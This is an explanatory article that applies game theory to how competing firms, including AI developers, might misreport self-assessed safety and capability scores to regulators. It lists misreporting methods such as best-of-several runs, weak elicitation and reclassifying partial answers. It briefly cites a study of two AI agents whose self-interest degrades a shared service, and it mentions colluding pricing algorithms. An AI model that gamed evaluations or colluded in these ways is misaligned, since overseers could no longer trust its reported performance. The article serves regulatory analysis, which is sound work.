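# How competing firms misreport their own safety and capability scores to regulators

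## Why a firm might misreport its own score

A self-assessed score is a number or level that a firm assigns to its own product based on its own tests. Regulators rely on these scores because the firm has the product, the test data and much of the expertise, and because testing every product independently would be expensive. However, the firm also has the most to gain or lose from the result. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out when a firm gains by reporting a false score and how that depends on what a competitor reports.

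A safety score, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses, is higher for safer systems. A capability score is higher for more capable systems, and a high one often brings stricter duties. The true score, θ (theta), is the score that a full and competent test would give. Misreporting means deliberately reporting a score above θ (overreporting) or below it (underreporting).

OpenAI's reply to US government auditors is an example of a self-assessed safety result. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots and obtained information from all of them that could help someone plan an attack. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and that this model generally refused more often and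 offered safer alternatives. The auditors did not verify this comparison, though nothing suggests that the result is wrong.

### Who receives the score and what they do with it

A firm's score could reach its competitors as well as its regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers report their safety evaluations, evidence of dangerous capabilities and incident records to government bodies, independent experts and other participating developers. Details of training runs and upcoming models would go only to government.

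In the same framework, a government body that receives a report can consult its own experts, ask the developer for more information, request or run further tests, and recommend changes to the standards. Regulators in general can use a score to decide which duties a firm must meet, whether it may release a product, or where to place it in a published ranking. Each of these uses makes some scores more profitable to report than others.

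Real reports are rarely a single number. Kolt and colleagues point out that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to hand over "information, reports, or records" without specifying what these had to contain. Treating a report as one score is a simplification that makes the incentives easier to analyse.

### Four incentives

A firm may gain from reporting a score that is too high or too low, depending on who reads it. Two of the cases below come from European law and two are invented. They show a motive to misreport, but none is evidence that a firm has acted on it.

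A firm may overstate safety to win approval. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, education and credit. For most of the listed uses, the provider follows an internal control procedure without a notified body (an outside organisation with authority to assess products), according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page. The provider verifies its own quality management system and checks its own technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Once these duties apply, a provider that finds a shortfall will have to fix the product before selling it. If it records a pass instead, it can sell at once, although authorities can still investigate later.

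**A firm might understate its model's capability to stay below a regulatory threshold.** The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue at the same time that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A low capability score, which the provider can produce itself, would support that argument. However, a firm would find it harder to distort a count of arithmetic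 operations than a test result, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

A developer may overstate its model's capability to impress customers and investors. Suppose it is about to raise money, and its coding model solves 70% of the problems in a well-known test on which a rival has published a score of 74%. Reporting 76% would make the developer look better than its rival to buyers who cannot run the test themselves. The same developer may want to give the regulator a low capability score. It would need separate tests to do both, because a single public score cannot be both high and low. Separate tests are possible since customers care about coding, while a regulator may care more about, for example, whether the model can help with biological weapons.

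A firm may understate its safety if the regulator rewards modest claims. Suppose a regulator worries about exaggeration and promises fewer inspections to whichever of two firms makes the more modest safety claim. Each firm then has a reason to report slightly less than the other, even if both products are very safe. The traveler's dilemma, the main model in the sections that follow, has this structure. A firm may also understate its safety if stricter rules would hurt its rivals more than itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. If those critics are right, an established firm could benefit from making its technology look more dangerous than its tests indicate.

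### Ways to misreport, and honest error

The crudest method is to invent a number. Suppose a chatbot refuses nine in ten dangerous requests, so its true safety score is 90%. The firm can report 97% instead. This kind of misreporting is easy to understand, and an auditor who obtains the test records can easily prove it.

A firm can inflate its score without falsifying any records by running a test several times and reporting only the best result. If its true score is 90% and each run consists of 200 requests, chance alone typically moves a run's result by about two percentage points in either direction. Reporting the best of five runs and leaving out the other four would therefore raise the reported score to about 92.5% on average.

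A firm can lower a capability score by minimizing elicitation, the effort and tools that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem in a test scores about 30% if it gets one attempt per problem. With ten independent attempts per problem, and credit for any success, it scores about 97%, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%. Weak elicitation can also raise a safety score, because testers who make little effort to get around a chatbot's safeguards will record few failures.

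Finally, a firm can reclassify results without changing the data. Suppose the chatbot refuses 180 of 200 dangerous requests, partly answers 12 and fully answers 8. Its score is 90% if partial answers count as failures and 96% if they count as refusals. If scores are given as levels, the firm can move a result from "high risk" to "medium risk" by changing the definition after seeing the data.

Omission is closely related to these methods. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on the documents in which developers describe their models, accepts that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that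 OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish. This allegation concerns missing reports rather than false scores.

Honest error can produce the same numbers as any of these methods. A test may contain faulty questions, a sample may be too small, or the testers may lack the skill to bring out a model's full abilities. A report is misreporting only if the firm knows, or believes, that the true score is different. The direction of an error may not show whether it was honest, because honest mistakes in AI tests probably do not fall evenly on both sides of θ. Unskilled testers tend to miss both a model's abilities and the weaknesses in its safeguards, so their capability scores come out too low and their safety scores too high, which is also what a firm seeking approval would want. The simplest game-theoretic models avoid this difficulty by assuming that each firm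 knows its own θ and chooses what to report.

### Two firms and an inflated safety score

In this invented example, two firms, A and B, sell equally safe products and compete for contracts worth €12 million in total. Each reports a safety score to a regulator, which publishes it, and buyers favour the higher score. Each firm can report honestly or inflate its score by a fixed amount. If both firms report honestly or both inflate, each wins €6 million. If only one inflates, it wins €10 million and the honest firm wins €2 million. Inflating also costs a firm €2 million on average, through later claims for damages and lost trust. The table gives each firm's result in millions of euros, with A's figure first.

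| | B reports honestly | B inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports honestly** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A inflates** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

The firms are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's plan, here either "report honestly" or "inflate". A *payoff* is what a player receives once both have chosen. A *best reply* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player.

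If B reports honestly, A earns 6 by doing the same and 8 by inflating. If B inflates, A earns 2 by staying honest and 4 by inflating. A does better by inflating in both cases, so honest reporting is a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same reasoning holds for B, so both firms inflate. The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If one firm went back to honest reporting, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2.

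Yet both firms would earn 6 if both were honest. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each do better by testifying against the other, although both would do better if both stayed silent. When both firms inflate their scores, the false scores match, so buyers split the contracts as they would have if both had been honest, and each firm bears a cost of €2 million without winning any extra business.

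Whether the firms inflate their scores depends on the cost of inflating, *c*. If its rival reports honestly, a firm gets 10 − *c* by inflating and 6 by reporting honestly. If its rival inflates, it gets 6 − *c* by inflating and 2 by reporting honestly. The gain from inflating is 4 − *c* in both cases, so both firms inflate when *c* is below 4 and report honestly when it is above 4. A regulator removes the dilemma if it can raise the expected cost of a false score above 4.

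Other changes produce a different game. Suppose that a score far above the rival's attracts suspicion, so that a firm inflating alone bears a cost of 5 instead of 2. Inflating against an honest rival now pays 5, which is less than the 6 from honest reporting, while inflating against an inflating rival still pays 4, which is more than 2. Honest reporting by both firms is then a Nash equilibrium, and so is inflation by both. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay about AI development as a whole, the answer likewise depends on the assumed payoffs. If firms report every year, with no known final year, they can also punish a rival's inflation in later rounds, and honest reporting can survive if both care enough about future profits.

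### Why competing firms may want common rules

Economists have used similar reasoning to study how much a firm invests in safety, a decision that comes before any report. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outdo people at most kinds of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the work. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, describes the model's two assumptions: firms see enormous value in being first, and unsafe AGI could lead to a catastrophe. The catastrophe would harm every firm, including those that did not cause it.

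As more firms enter, each one devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and the risk rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which the race continues even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, but the effect reverses above it.

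A firm in this position may want rules that bind everyone, because they relieve the pressure to give up safety in order to keep pace. Bueno de Mesquita therefore argues that a firm's call for industry-wide regulation need not be public-minded restraint. In the model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a commitment by one firm would achieve nothing, since inflating remains A's best reply even when B is certain to be honest. Only a rule that covers both firms can raise their payoffs from 4 to 6 in that game. The Chicago model contains no safety scores or reports, so applying it to reporting is an analogy.

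Its conclusion about competition is also contested. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that buy access to an AI system and lose money when it is unsafe. The provider can therefore charge more for a safer system, and competition among the buyers generally leads to more investment in safety. In the earlier model, firms instead race for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first.

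Fudenberg and Koh find that whether firms race depends on the risk of disaster. In their model, two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI, and both face this risk once the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises over time. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. They do not model false reports, but a firm that underreports its capability score could have much the same effect by hiding its lead from a rival.

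## The traveler's dilemma as a model of two firms reporting a score

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named it also collects a bonus, while the other player pays a penalty. The economist Kaushik Basu devised the game in 1994, partly to challenge economists' definition of rational behaviour. It suits the reporting problem because one character in Basu's story, like a regulator, must put a figure on something that only the claimants know about, and tries to get the truth by comparing their two claims. No published work appears to apply the game to AI developers' self-reported scores, so the application to firms below is a constructed model and not an established result.

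### Basu's lost antiques

In Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu describes two travelers, Lucy and Pete, who return from a remote island with identical antiques that the airline damages. An airline manager is willing to compensate them but does not know what the antiques are worth, and he expects the travelers to inflate the price if he asks. So he has each of them write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the numbers match, he takes that number as the true price and pays it to both. If they differ, he takes the lower number as the true price and assumes that the traveler who wrote the higher one is cheating. He then pays both the lower number, adding $2 for the traveler who wrote it and deducting $2 from the other. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

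Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, give the payoffs in general form. Let L be the lowest permitted claim, H the highest, and R the size of both the bonus and the penalty. If one player claims *a* and the other claims *b*, the first player receives:

- *a* + R if *a* is lower than *b*
- *a* if the two claims are equal
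- *b* − R if *a* is higher than *b*

In Basu's version, L = 2, H = 100 and R = 2. The true price of the antiques does not appear in the formula.

### Why the travelers should both claim 2

Suppose both travelers plan to write 100, which would give them $100 each. Lucy can do better by writing 99, which would give her $99 plus the $2 bonus, or $101. Pete can work this out too, and if both write 99, they get $99 each. Lucy would then do better with 98, which pays $100. At any shared claim above 2, a traveler who goes one dollar lower gives up $1 on the claim but gains the $2 bonus. The undercutting stops only at 2, the lowest claim allowed. If just one traveler then claims more than 2, that traveler receives $2 minus the $2 penalty, or nothing.

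The pair (2, 2) is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The only pairs left to check are those with different claims. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, Pete gets $44, but he would get $46 by matching her and $47 by writing 45. The higher claimant can always gain by lowering their claim to match the other, so no pair of different claims is an equilibrium, and (2, 2) is the only one.

We can also reach the same answer by eliminating claims one at a time. The table compares what Lucy receives from writing 100 and from writing 99.

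| Pete writes | Lucy gets from 100 | Lucy gets from 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 98 or less | Pete's number minus 2 | Pete's number minus 2 |
| 99 | 97 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 |

Writing 99 *weakly dominates* writing 100, meaning that it is never worse and is sometimes better, so a traveler who cares only about money can cross out 100. Once both travelers have done so, 99 is the highest claim left, and 98 weakly dominates it for the same reason. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, follow this argument down to 2, which takes 98 deletions.

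Halpern and Pass also quote a textbook objection that this method crosses out 100 because Pete might write 99 or 100, but later assumes that he will write neither. Even if the objection is right, the high claims are still ruled out in this game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) also arrives at (2, 2) by removing only *strictly* dominated claims, which are always worse than some alternative. A suitable random mixture of lower claims beats 100 in every case, although no single claim does.

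The argument relies on strong assumptions about what the travelers expect of each other. To cross out 100, Lucy only has to consider her own payoff. To cross out 99, she must also expect Pete to have crossed out 100, and to cross out 98, she must expect Pete to expect the same of her. Game theorists call the unlimited version of this chain *common knowledge of rationality*. In a companion piece, Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, Basu writes that he believes this assumption causes the conflict between the formal answer and most people's intuition, and that the intuition is right. Most people claim far more than 2 when the bonus is small.

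### A chain of prisoner's dilemmas

If the travelers may write only 2 or 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives Lucy's payoff first.

| | Pete writes 3 | Pete writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lucy writes 3** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lucy writes 2** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Writing 2 pays Lucy more whether Pete writes 2 or 3, and the same is true for Pete. They end up with $2 each, when they could have had $3 each by both writing 3. The two firms in the previous section that inflated their safety scores were in the same position. Any two neighbouring claims, such as 99 and 100, also form a prisoner's dilemma when R is 2.

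The full game is different because no claim is best against every claim the other traveler might make. If Pete writes 50, Lucy does best with 49, which pays $51, while writing 2 would pay her only $4. Ramírez and colleagues point out that two claims far apart, such as 2 and 100, form a *coordination game*, in which each player does best by matching the other. Against 100, writing 100 pays $100 and writing 2 pays $4. Against 2, writing 2 pays $2 and writing 100 pays nothing. If these were the only options, both travelers could safely settle on 100. They cannot in Basu's game, because each would gain by writing 99 against 100, then 98 against 99, and so on.

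### Safety scores under the manager's rule

In this model, the travelers are two firms, A and B, that sell similar AI systems. Each reports a safety score between 2 and 100 to a regulator that cannot run its own tests and suspects both of exaggerating. Like the airline manager, the regulator applies the lower score to both firms. It treats the firm that reported the lower score as candid and the other as exaggerating.

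A higher agreed score benefits both firms because it brings lighter duties, and each point is worth one unit of money to each firm. The firm that reports the lower score gains a bonus worth two units, perhaps a faster approval, and the other firm bears a penalty of the same size, perhaps an extra inspection. These are the payoffs in Basu's game.

Suppose both systems are quite safe, with a true score of 90. If both firms report 90, each earns 90. If A reports 89 instead, it earns 91 and B earns 87. B would then do better with 88, and the undercutting continues until both firms report 2 and earn 2. Each has understated its system's safety by 88 points.

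Now suppose that both systems are poor, with a true score of 30. Honest reports would earn each firm 30. If A reported 29 instead, it would earn 31 and B would earn 27, so the same process starts from a lower score and again ends with both firms reporting 2.

A regulator that receives two reports of 2 therefore learns nothing about the products. If it thought beforehand that true scores of 90 and 30 were equally likely, it should still think so afterwards. It cannot tell which firm is safer either, because a firm with a true score of 90 and a rival with a true score of 30 would both report 2. The rule stops firms from inflating their scores, as intended, but only by making them understate their scores. It also gives them no reason to improve their products, since a firm that raised its true score from 30 to 90 would get the same treatment as before.

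The manager is wrong to take matching claims as a sign of honesty, for the same reason. His payments push both travelers to the same number. Umbhauer (2019), in *Traveler's dilemma*, calls his justification "fake" and notes that this equilibrium is the same whatever the antiques are worth.

Umbhauer also considers travelers who dislike claiming more than their luggage is worth. The equilibrium is still (2, 2), because this dislike gives them another reason to avoid high claims but no reason to stop undercutting. A firm that disliked understating its score just as much would behave differently. If both firms truthfully reported 90, a firm could gain one unit by reporting 89, but it would refuse if its dislike of making a false report outweighed that gain. Audits and fines can similarly deter firms that don't mind misreporting.

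### Capability scores and the direction of the rule

With capability scores, the firms' preferences are reversed. Both want a low agreed score, because a high one brings stricter duties. Suppose each point lowers each firm's payoff by one unit. As a precaution, the regulator applies the higher of the two reports to both firms. It gives two units to the firm that reported the higher score, again for candour, and takes two from the other.

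If both firms report 2, each bears a cost of 2. If A reports 3 instead, the agreed score costs it 3, but the bonus of 2 reduces its net cost to 1. B's cost rises to 5. B now has a reason to report 4, and the reports rise until both reach 100. Neither firm can then gain by lowering its report, because a firm that reported 99 would still be assigned a score of 100 and would also incur the penalty. Both firms end up reporting 100 whether their models' true capability scores are both 30 or both 90. Replacing each report *n* with 102 − *n* turns this back into Basu's game.

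The firms may want a high or a low agreed score, and the regulator may adopt and reward the higher or the lower report. This gives four cases.

| | Regulator adopts and favours the lower report | Regulator adopts and favours the higher report |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms prefer a high agreed score** (as with safety) | Reports fall to L. Dilemma: both firms would earn more at H. | Reports rise to H. No dilemma: both firms get the score they want. |
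| **Firms prefer a low agreed score** (as with capability) | Reports fall to L. No dilemma: both firms get the score they want. | Reports rise to H. Dilemma: both firms would earn more at L. |

Within each column, the reports converge on the same score regardless of the firms' preferences or true scores. Their preferences determine only whether they regret the result. For example, if both firms want a high safety score and the regulator favours the higher report, each firm's best choice is to report 100 whatever its rival does, and both are happy with the outcome.

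In the two dilemmas, misreporting also leads to stricter treatment. A safe product with a reported safety score of 2, or a weak model with a reported capability score of 100, will face more duties than it needs. In the other two cases, a dangerous product can pass as safe or a powerful model as weak. A regulator that worried only about being too lenient might therefore prefer the dilemmas, but it would then treat every firm as the worst case and could not direct its inspectors to the products that need them.

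In the top right case, as in the inflation game in the previous section, buyers favour the higher safety score. Both firms regretted the outcome of that game because they were competing for a fixed sum and inflating their scores reduced their payoffs. Here both firms benefit from the higher score and lose nothing by reporting falsely.

### A related case with two AI agents

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) applies the traveler's dilemma differently, to two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses the quality of its own part, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent values the overall quality but also gets a benefit, worth 4 in the paper's example, from choosing a lower quality than the other. If they choose the same level, each gets half of that benefit.

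If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Subtracting 2 from every payoff gives a traveler's dilemma with L = 0, H = 7 and R = 2.

Conitzer and Oesterheld use the example to argue that making each AI agent share human goals may not be enough. People care about the overall quality, and both agents' payoffs stay within 4 points of it, yet the equilibrium produces the worst possible service. They add that typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff would also lead to this outcome.

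The agents in this example choose the actual quality of the service, so the service is bad when they reach 0. The firms choose only what to say about a product that already exists. If both report a safety score of 2, their products are as safe as before, but the regulator no longer knows how safe they are. The example shows that researchers have found the game useful for thinking about AI, but it is not evidence about how developers report.

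### Where the model fits poorly

**The true score has no effect on payoffs.** This assumption produces the most striking result but is also the easiest to doubt. A real firm has test records an inspector might obtain, and its customers may discover that the product is worse than claimed. The true value can also influence behaviour even when it does not affect payoffs. When Umbhauer told students what the luggage was worth, many chose claims close to that value.

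Umbhauer then builds this effect into a new version of the game. Each traveler has a minimum below which they refuse to claim, and neither knows the other's. Each minimum is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the value of the luggage. A traveler with no minimum can now safely claim more than zero, because the other traveler may be unwilling to go that low. With luggage worth 50 and a bonus of 2, this traveler claims about 36 in equilibrium.

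The same formula applies to the two firms if each knows that the other's lowest acceptable report lies between zero and the true score they share. A firm with no minimum would report about 74 when the true score is 90 and about 18 when it is 30. Both reports are too low, but a regulator could now tell the good products from the bad ones. The result depends on firms being reluctant to report far below the true score, and on each knowing that the other might be reluctant too.

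Regulators can also deliberately use audits to make what a firm pays depend on the truth. In *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021) study firms that report their own pollution and pay a fee on each unit they report. The regulator is more likely to audit a firm whose report is low relative to the others. An audit reveals the firm's actual emissions, and the firm pays a fine for each unit it hid.

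This comparison rule favours higher reports, as the rule for capability scores did, but reports do not rise to the top of the scale. A firm that has already reported all its emissions does not risk a penalty from an audit, so reporting more would only add to its fees. The manager's rule does not stop claims at the true value because it compares each claim only with the other.

**There are more than two firms.** The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave nine AI companies grades ranging from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A review panel was involved, so these scores are not self-assessed, but they show how many developers a regulator might have to compare.

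The game extends to nine firms. Suppose the regulator applies the lowest safety report to all of them, rewards whoever made it and penalises the rest. If all nine report 100, any one of them can earn 101 by reporting 99, and the only stable outcome is again that everyone reports 2. In practice, high reports would be harder to maintain with nine firms than with two, because any one firm can start the undercutting. If each firm independently had a 95% chance of not undercutting, the chance that none did would be about 90% with two firms and about 63% with nine.

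**Firms report more than once.** The Future of Life Institute's index also lists most companies' grades from the previous edition, and a regulator could ask for new scores every year. As in the inflation game, a firm could then punish its rival in later rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma called *grim trigger*, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

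In the safety-score game, the equivalent strategy is to report 100 until a rival reports less, and then to report 2 every year. A firm that undercuts gains one unit in the first year and loses 98 units in every later year. If there is no known final year, the threat deters undercutting as long as a firm values next year's profit at slightly more than 1% of this year's, so even a very impatient firm would keep reporting 100.

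But repetition does not make the reports true. The same threat that could keep both firms at an honest 90 could also keep them at 100 when the true score is 30, and they earn more at 100. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that repeated games usually have many equilibria and that the theory does not determine which one the players will choose. They also describe an earlier model of players in a social network in which a gradual change in conditions could suddenly turn full cooperation into none. They see cooperation mainly as a goal but acknowledge that it can be harmful, as when pricing algorithms collude. It would also be harmful if two firms cooperated by overstating their safety.

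**One firm may see the other's report before filing its own.** Reporting on different days does not alone change the prediction. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) compares a version of the game in which both travelers choose at once with one in which they choose in turn, but the second traveler cannot see the first's choice. Both versions have the same Nash equilibrium.

If A instead publishes its report first, B will report one point less, so A should report the highest score it can. A reports 100 and B reports 99, which gives A 97 and B 101. Both do far better than at (2, 2). *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* likewise finds that letting one player commit first raises payoffs considerably in this game. The regulator is no better informed than when both firms reported 2, because it would receive reports of 100 and 99 whatever the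 true score was.

Many scores are levels, which can remove the incentive to undercut. A firm gains by undercutting because it can lower its report by a single point. If the regulator accepts only multiples of ten, a firm that moved from 100 to 90 would lose ten units to gain a bonus of two, so it stays at 100. Every pair of matching reports is then a Nash equilibrium. Umbhauer makes this point about travelers, many of whom seem to think in multiples of five or ten. A scale of "low", "medium" and "high" could work the same way if a change of level matters more than the bonus. Two firms could then both report the true level, but they could also both report the level they prefer.

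**Firms do not all have the same duties.** In the game, the regulator applies one agreed score to both players, and a point is worth the same to each. This is probably the least realistic part of the model. A regulator would normally base each firm's duties on its own product, as the EU AI Act does for general-purpose models.

Undercutting can continue even when a score is worth more to one firm than to the other. Suppose each point of the agreed safety score is worth three units to A and one unit to B, and the bonus is still two. A will not undercut, because it would lose three units to gain two. B will, and once it has reported 99, A does best to match it. B then moves to 98. The reports still fall to 2, with B starting every cut.

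Differences in who must meet a standard can matter more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, for a specialist firm that adapts it, or for both. If the regulator imposes a weak minimum on the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than with no rule, because the creator can invest very little in safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. In this model, the firms invest in actual safety, and the regulator does not rely on what they report. A model of reporting that gave firms different duties would need to account for the possibility that one firm's false score shifts work or risk onto another.

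## How the size of the bonus and the penalty changes the prediction

A regulator that rewards the lower of two reports has to decide how large the bonus and penalty, R, should be. The Nash equilibrium is little help, because its prediction is the same for any R above a low threshold, whether 2 or 50. Other theories, which assume less about how well the players reason, predict that the size of R matters a great deal.

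### The threshold

If both firms report *n*, each earns *n*. A firm that reports *n* − 1 instead earns *n* − 1 + R, so undercutting by one point changes its payoff by R − 1. With R at 0.5, a firm that moves from 90 to 89 earns 89.5, less than the 90 it would have earned by staying. Reporting 91 would also earn it 89.5, because the agreed score would stay at 90 and the firm would lose 0.5 to the penalty. Every matched pair of reports is therefore a Nash equilibrium when R is below 1. The same is true when R is exactly 1, because undercutting by one point then leaves the firm's payoff unchanged.

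When R is above 1, a firm gains by undercutting a matching report unless both firms are already reporting L, so the only equilibrium is for both to report L. With R at 0.99, two firms could both go on reporting 100, but with R at 1.01, both are predicted to report 2. The threshold is 1 only because reports can differ by one point. On a scale with steps of *s* points, the threshold is *s*, which is why a bonus of 2 had no effect when reports had to be multiples of ten.

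Raising R further does not change the equilibrium. Veconlab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game*, a teaching page from the University of Virginia, makes the same point. If both firms report 2, a firm that raises its report earns 2 − R, which is 0 when R is 2 and −48 when R is 50. The firm has no reason to raise its report in either case.

Yet the two games feel very different to play. If A reports an honest 90 and B undercuts it with 89, A earns 87 when R is 2 but only 39 when R is 50. Ramírez and colleagues give a rule that captures part of this difference. Two reports that are *s* points apart form a prisoner's dilemma if *s* is smaller than R, and a coordination game otherwise. Only neighbouring reports form a prisoner's dilemma when R is 2, but reports as far apart as 2 and 51 do when R is 50.

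### Separating the bonus from the penalty

The usual version of the game sets the bonus equal to the penalty, which obscures their different effects. Suppose the firm with the lower report gains B and the firm with the higher report loses P. If both firms report *n*, a firm that lowers its report by one point changes its payoff by B − 1, and a firm that raises its report by any amount loses P, so only the bonus can give either firm a reason to change its report.

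With a penalty of 20 and no bonus, if both firms report 90, a firm that switches to 89 earns 89 and one that switches to 91 earns 70. Neither switch raises the firm's earnings, and the same is true if both firms report 30 or 100. If the reports differ, the firm with the lower report can earn more by matching the other. For example, if A reports 46 and B reports 100, A earns 46 but could earn 100 by reporting 100. The Nash equilibria are therefore all the matched pairs and only those, whatever the size of the penalty. A bonus of up to 1 does not change this.

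Suppose the bonus is 2, there is no penalty, and both firms report 90. A firm that moves to 89 earns 91, while its rival gets 89 and could earn 90 by moving to 88. The reports still fall to the bottom of the scale. The only difference from the standard game is that a firm can stay at 3 while its rival reports 2, because it loses nothing by reporting the higher score. Even a tiny penalty would give it a reason to move to 2.

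### A regulator who can only fine

Many regulators can fine firms but cannot reward them. With fines alone, a comparison rule avoids the collapse to 2 but does not ensure honest reports. If both products have a true score of 90, both firms reporting 90 is an equilibrium, but so is both reporting 100, which gives each firm a higher payoff. The rule only penalises differences between reports, so it does not penalise two firms that both report 100.

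Honest reporting is not an equilibrium when the products differ. Suppose the true scores are 90 and 30, and both firms report truthfully. The regulator fines the safer firm 20 even though its report is true, so that firm earns 30 − 20, or 10, and would do better by reporting 30. The less safe firm earns 30 and would do better by reporting 90.

The size of the fine can still matter if a firm is unsure what its rival will report. Suppose A thinks B will report either 100 or 90. Reporting 90 earns A 90 either way. Reporting 100 earns A 100 if B also reports 100, and 90 − P if B reports 90, where P is the fine. A should report 100 only if it thinks the chance of B reporting 100 is above P/(10 + P). This threshold is about 17% for a fine of 2 and 90% for a fine of 90. A large fine therefore makes the lower report the safer choice, whether or not it is true.

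A fine can also accidentally create a bonus for the rival if customers learn which firm paid it and some of them switch. If the rival gains a tenth of what the fined firm loses, a fine of 20 comes with a bonus of 2. That is above the threshold, so undercutting becomes profitable again. A regulator who wants a penalty without a bonus has to consider how much the rival would gain from customers switching.

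### Players who usually choose the better report

The Nash equilibrium assumes that each firm always picks its best reply. In a quantal response equilibrium, firms choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe such a player as someone who misjudges each option's expected payoff by a random amount and then picks the option that looks best. In the most common version, called logit, the probability of choosing report *k* is

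p(k) = exp(β·u(k)) / Σ exp(β·u(j)), summed over every possible report *j*.

Here u(k) is a firm's expected payoff from reporting *k*, given the probabilities of the rival's possible reports. The firm chooses at random when its precision, β, is 0, and comes closer to always choosing the best reply as β grows. In equilibrium, both firms' probabilities satisfy the formula.

Suppose the scale has only four scores, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with β = 0.5 and R = 2. If the rival picks each score a quarter of the time, the expected payoffs from reporting 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 3.5, 3.25, 2.75 and 2. The formula turns these into probabilities of about 33%, 29%, 23% and 16%. But the rival is doing the same calculation, so its probabilities change too, and the payoffs have to be recalculated. The probabilities settle after a few rounds. The table shows the results for R = 2 and R = 5.

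| Report | Expected payoff, R = 2 | Probability, R = 2 | Expected payoff, R = 5 | Probability, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 38% | 3.1 | 78% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 27% | −1.1 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 20% | −1.8 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 15% | −2.4 | 5% |

The Nash prediction is a report of 2 in both cases. If firms occasionally make mistakes, a firm reports 2 about twice as often when R is 5, because mistakes then reduce its payoff more, and firms make mistakes less often when they have more to lose.

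On such a short scale, even an R of 2 is large. On a longer scale, a small R can make high reports the most likely ones. When a firm raises its report from *k* to *k* + 1, it gains one point if the rival reports *k* + 1 or more. It loses R if the rival reports exactly *k* or *k* + 1, because it either gives up the bonus or incurs the penalty. Its expected payoff therefore changes by

Pr(rival reports *k* + 1 or more) − R × Pr(rival reports *k* or *k* + 1).

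If the rival's reports are spread over a hundred numbers, the second probability is small, so only a large R can outweigh the first.

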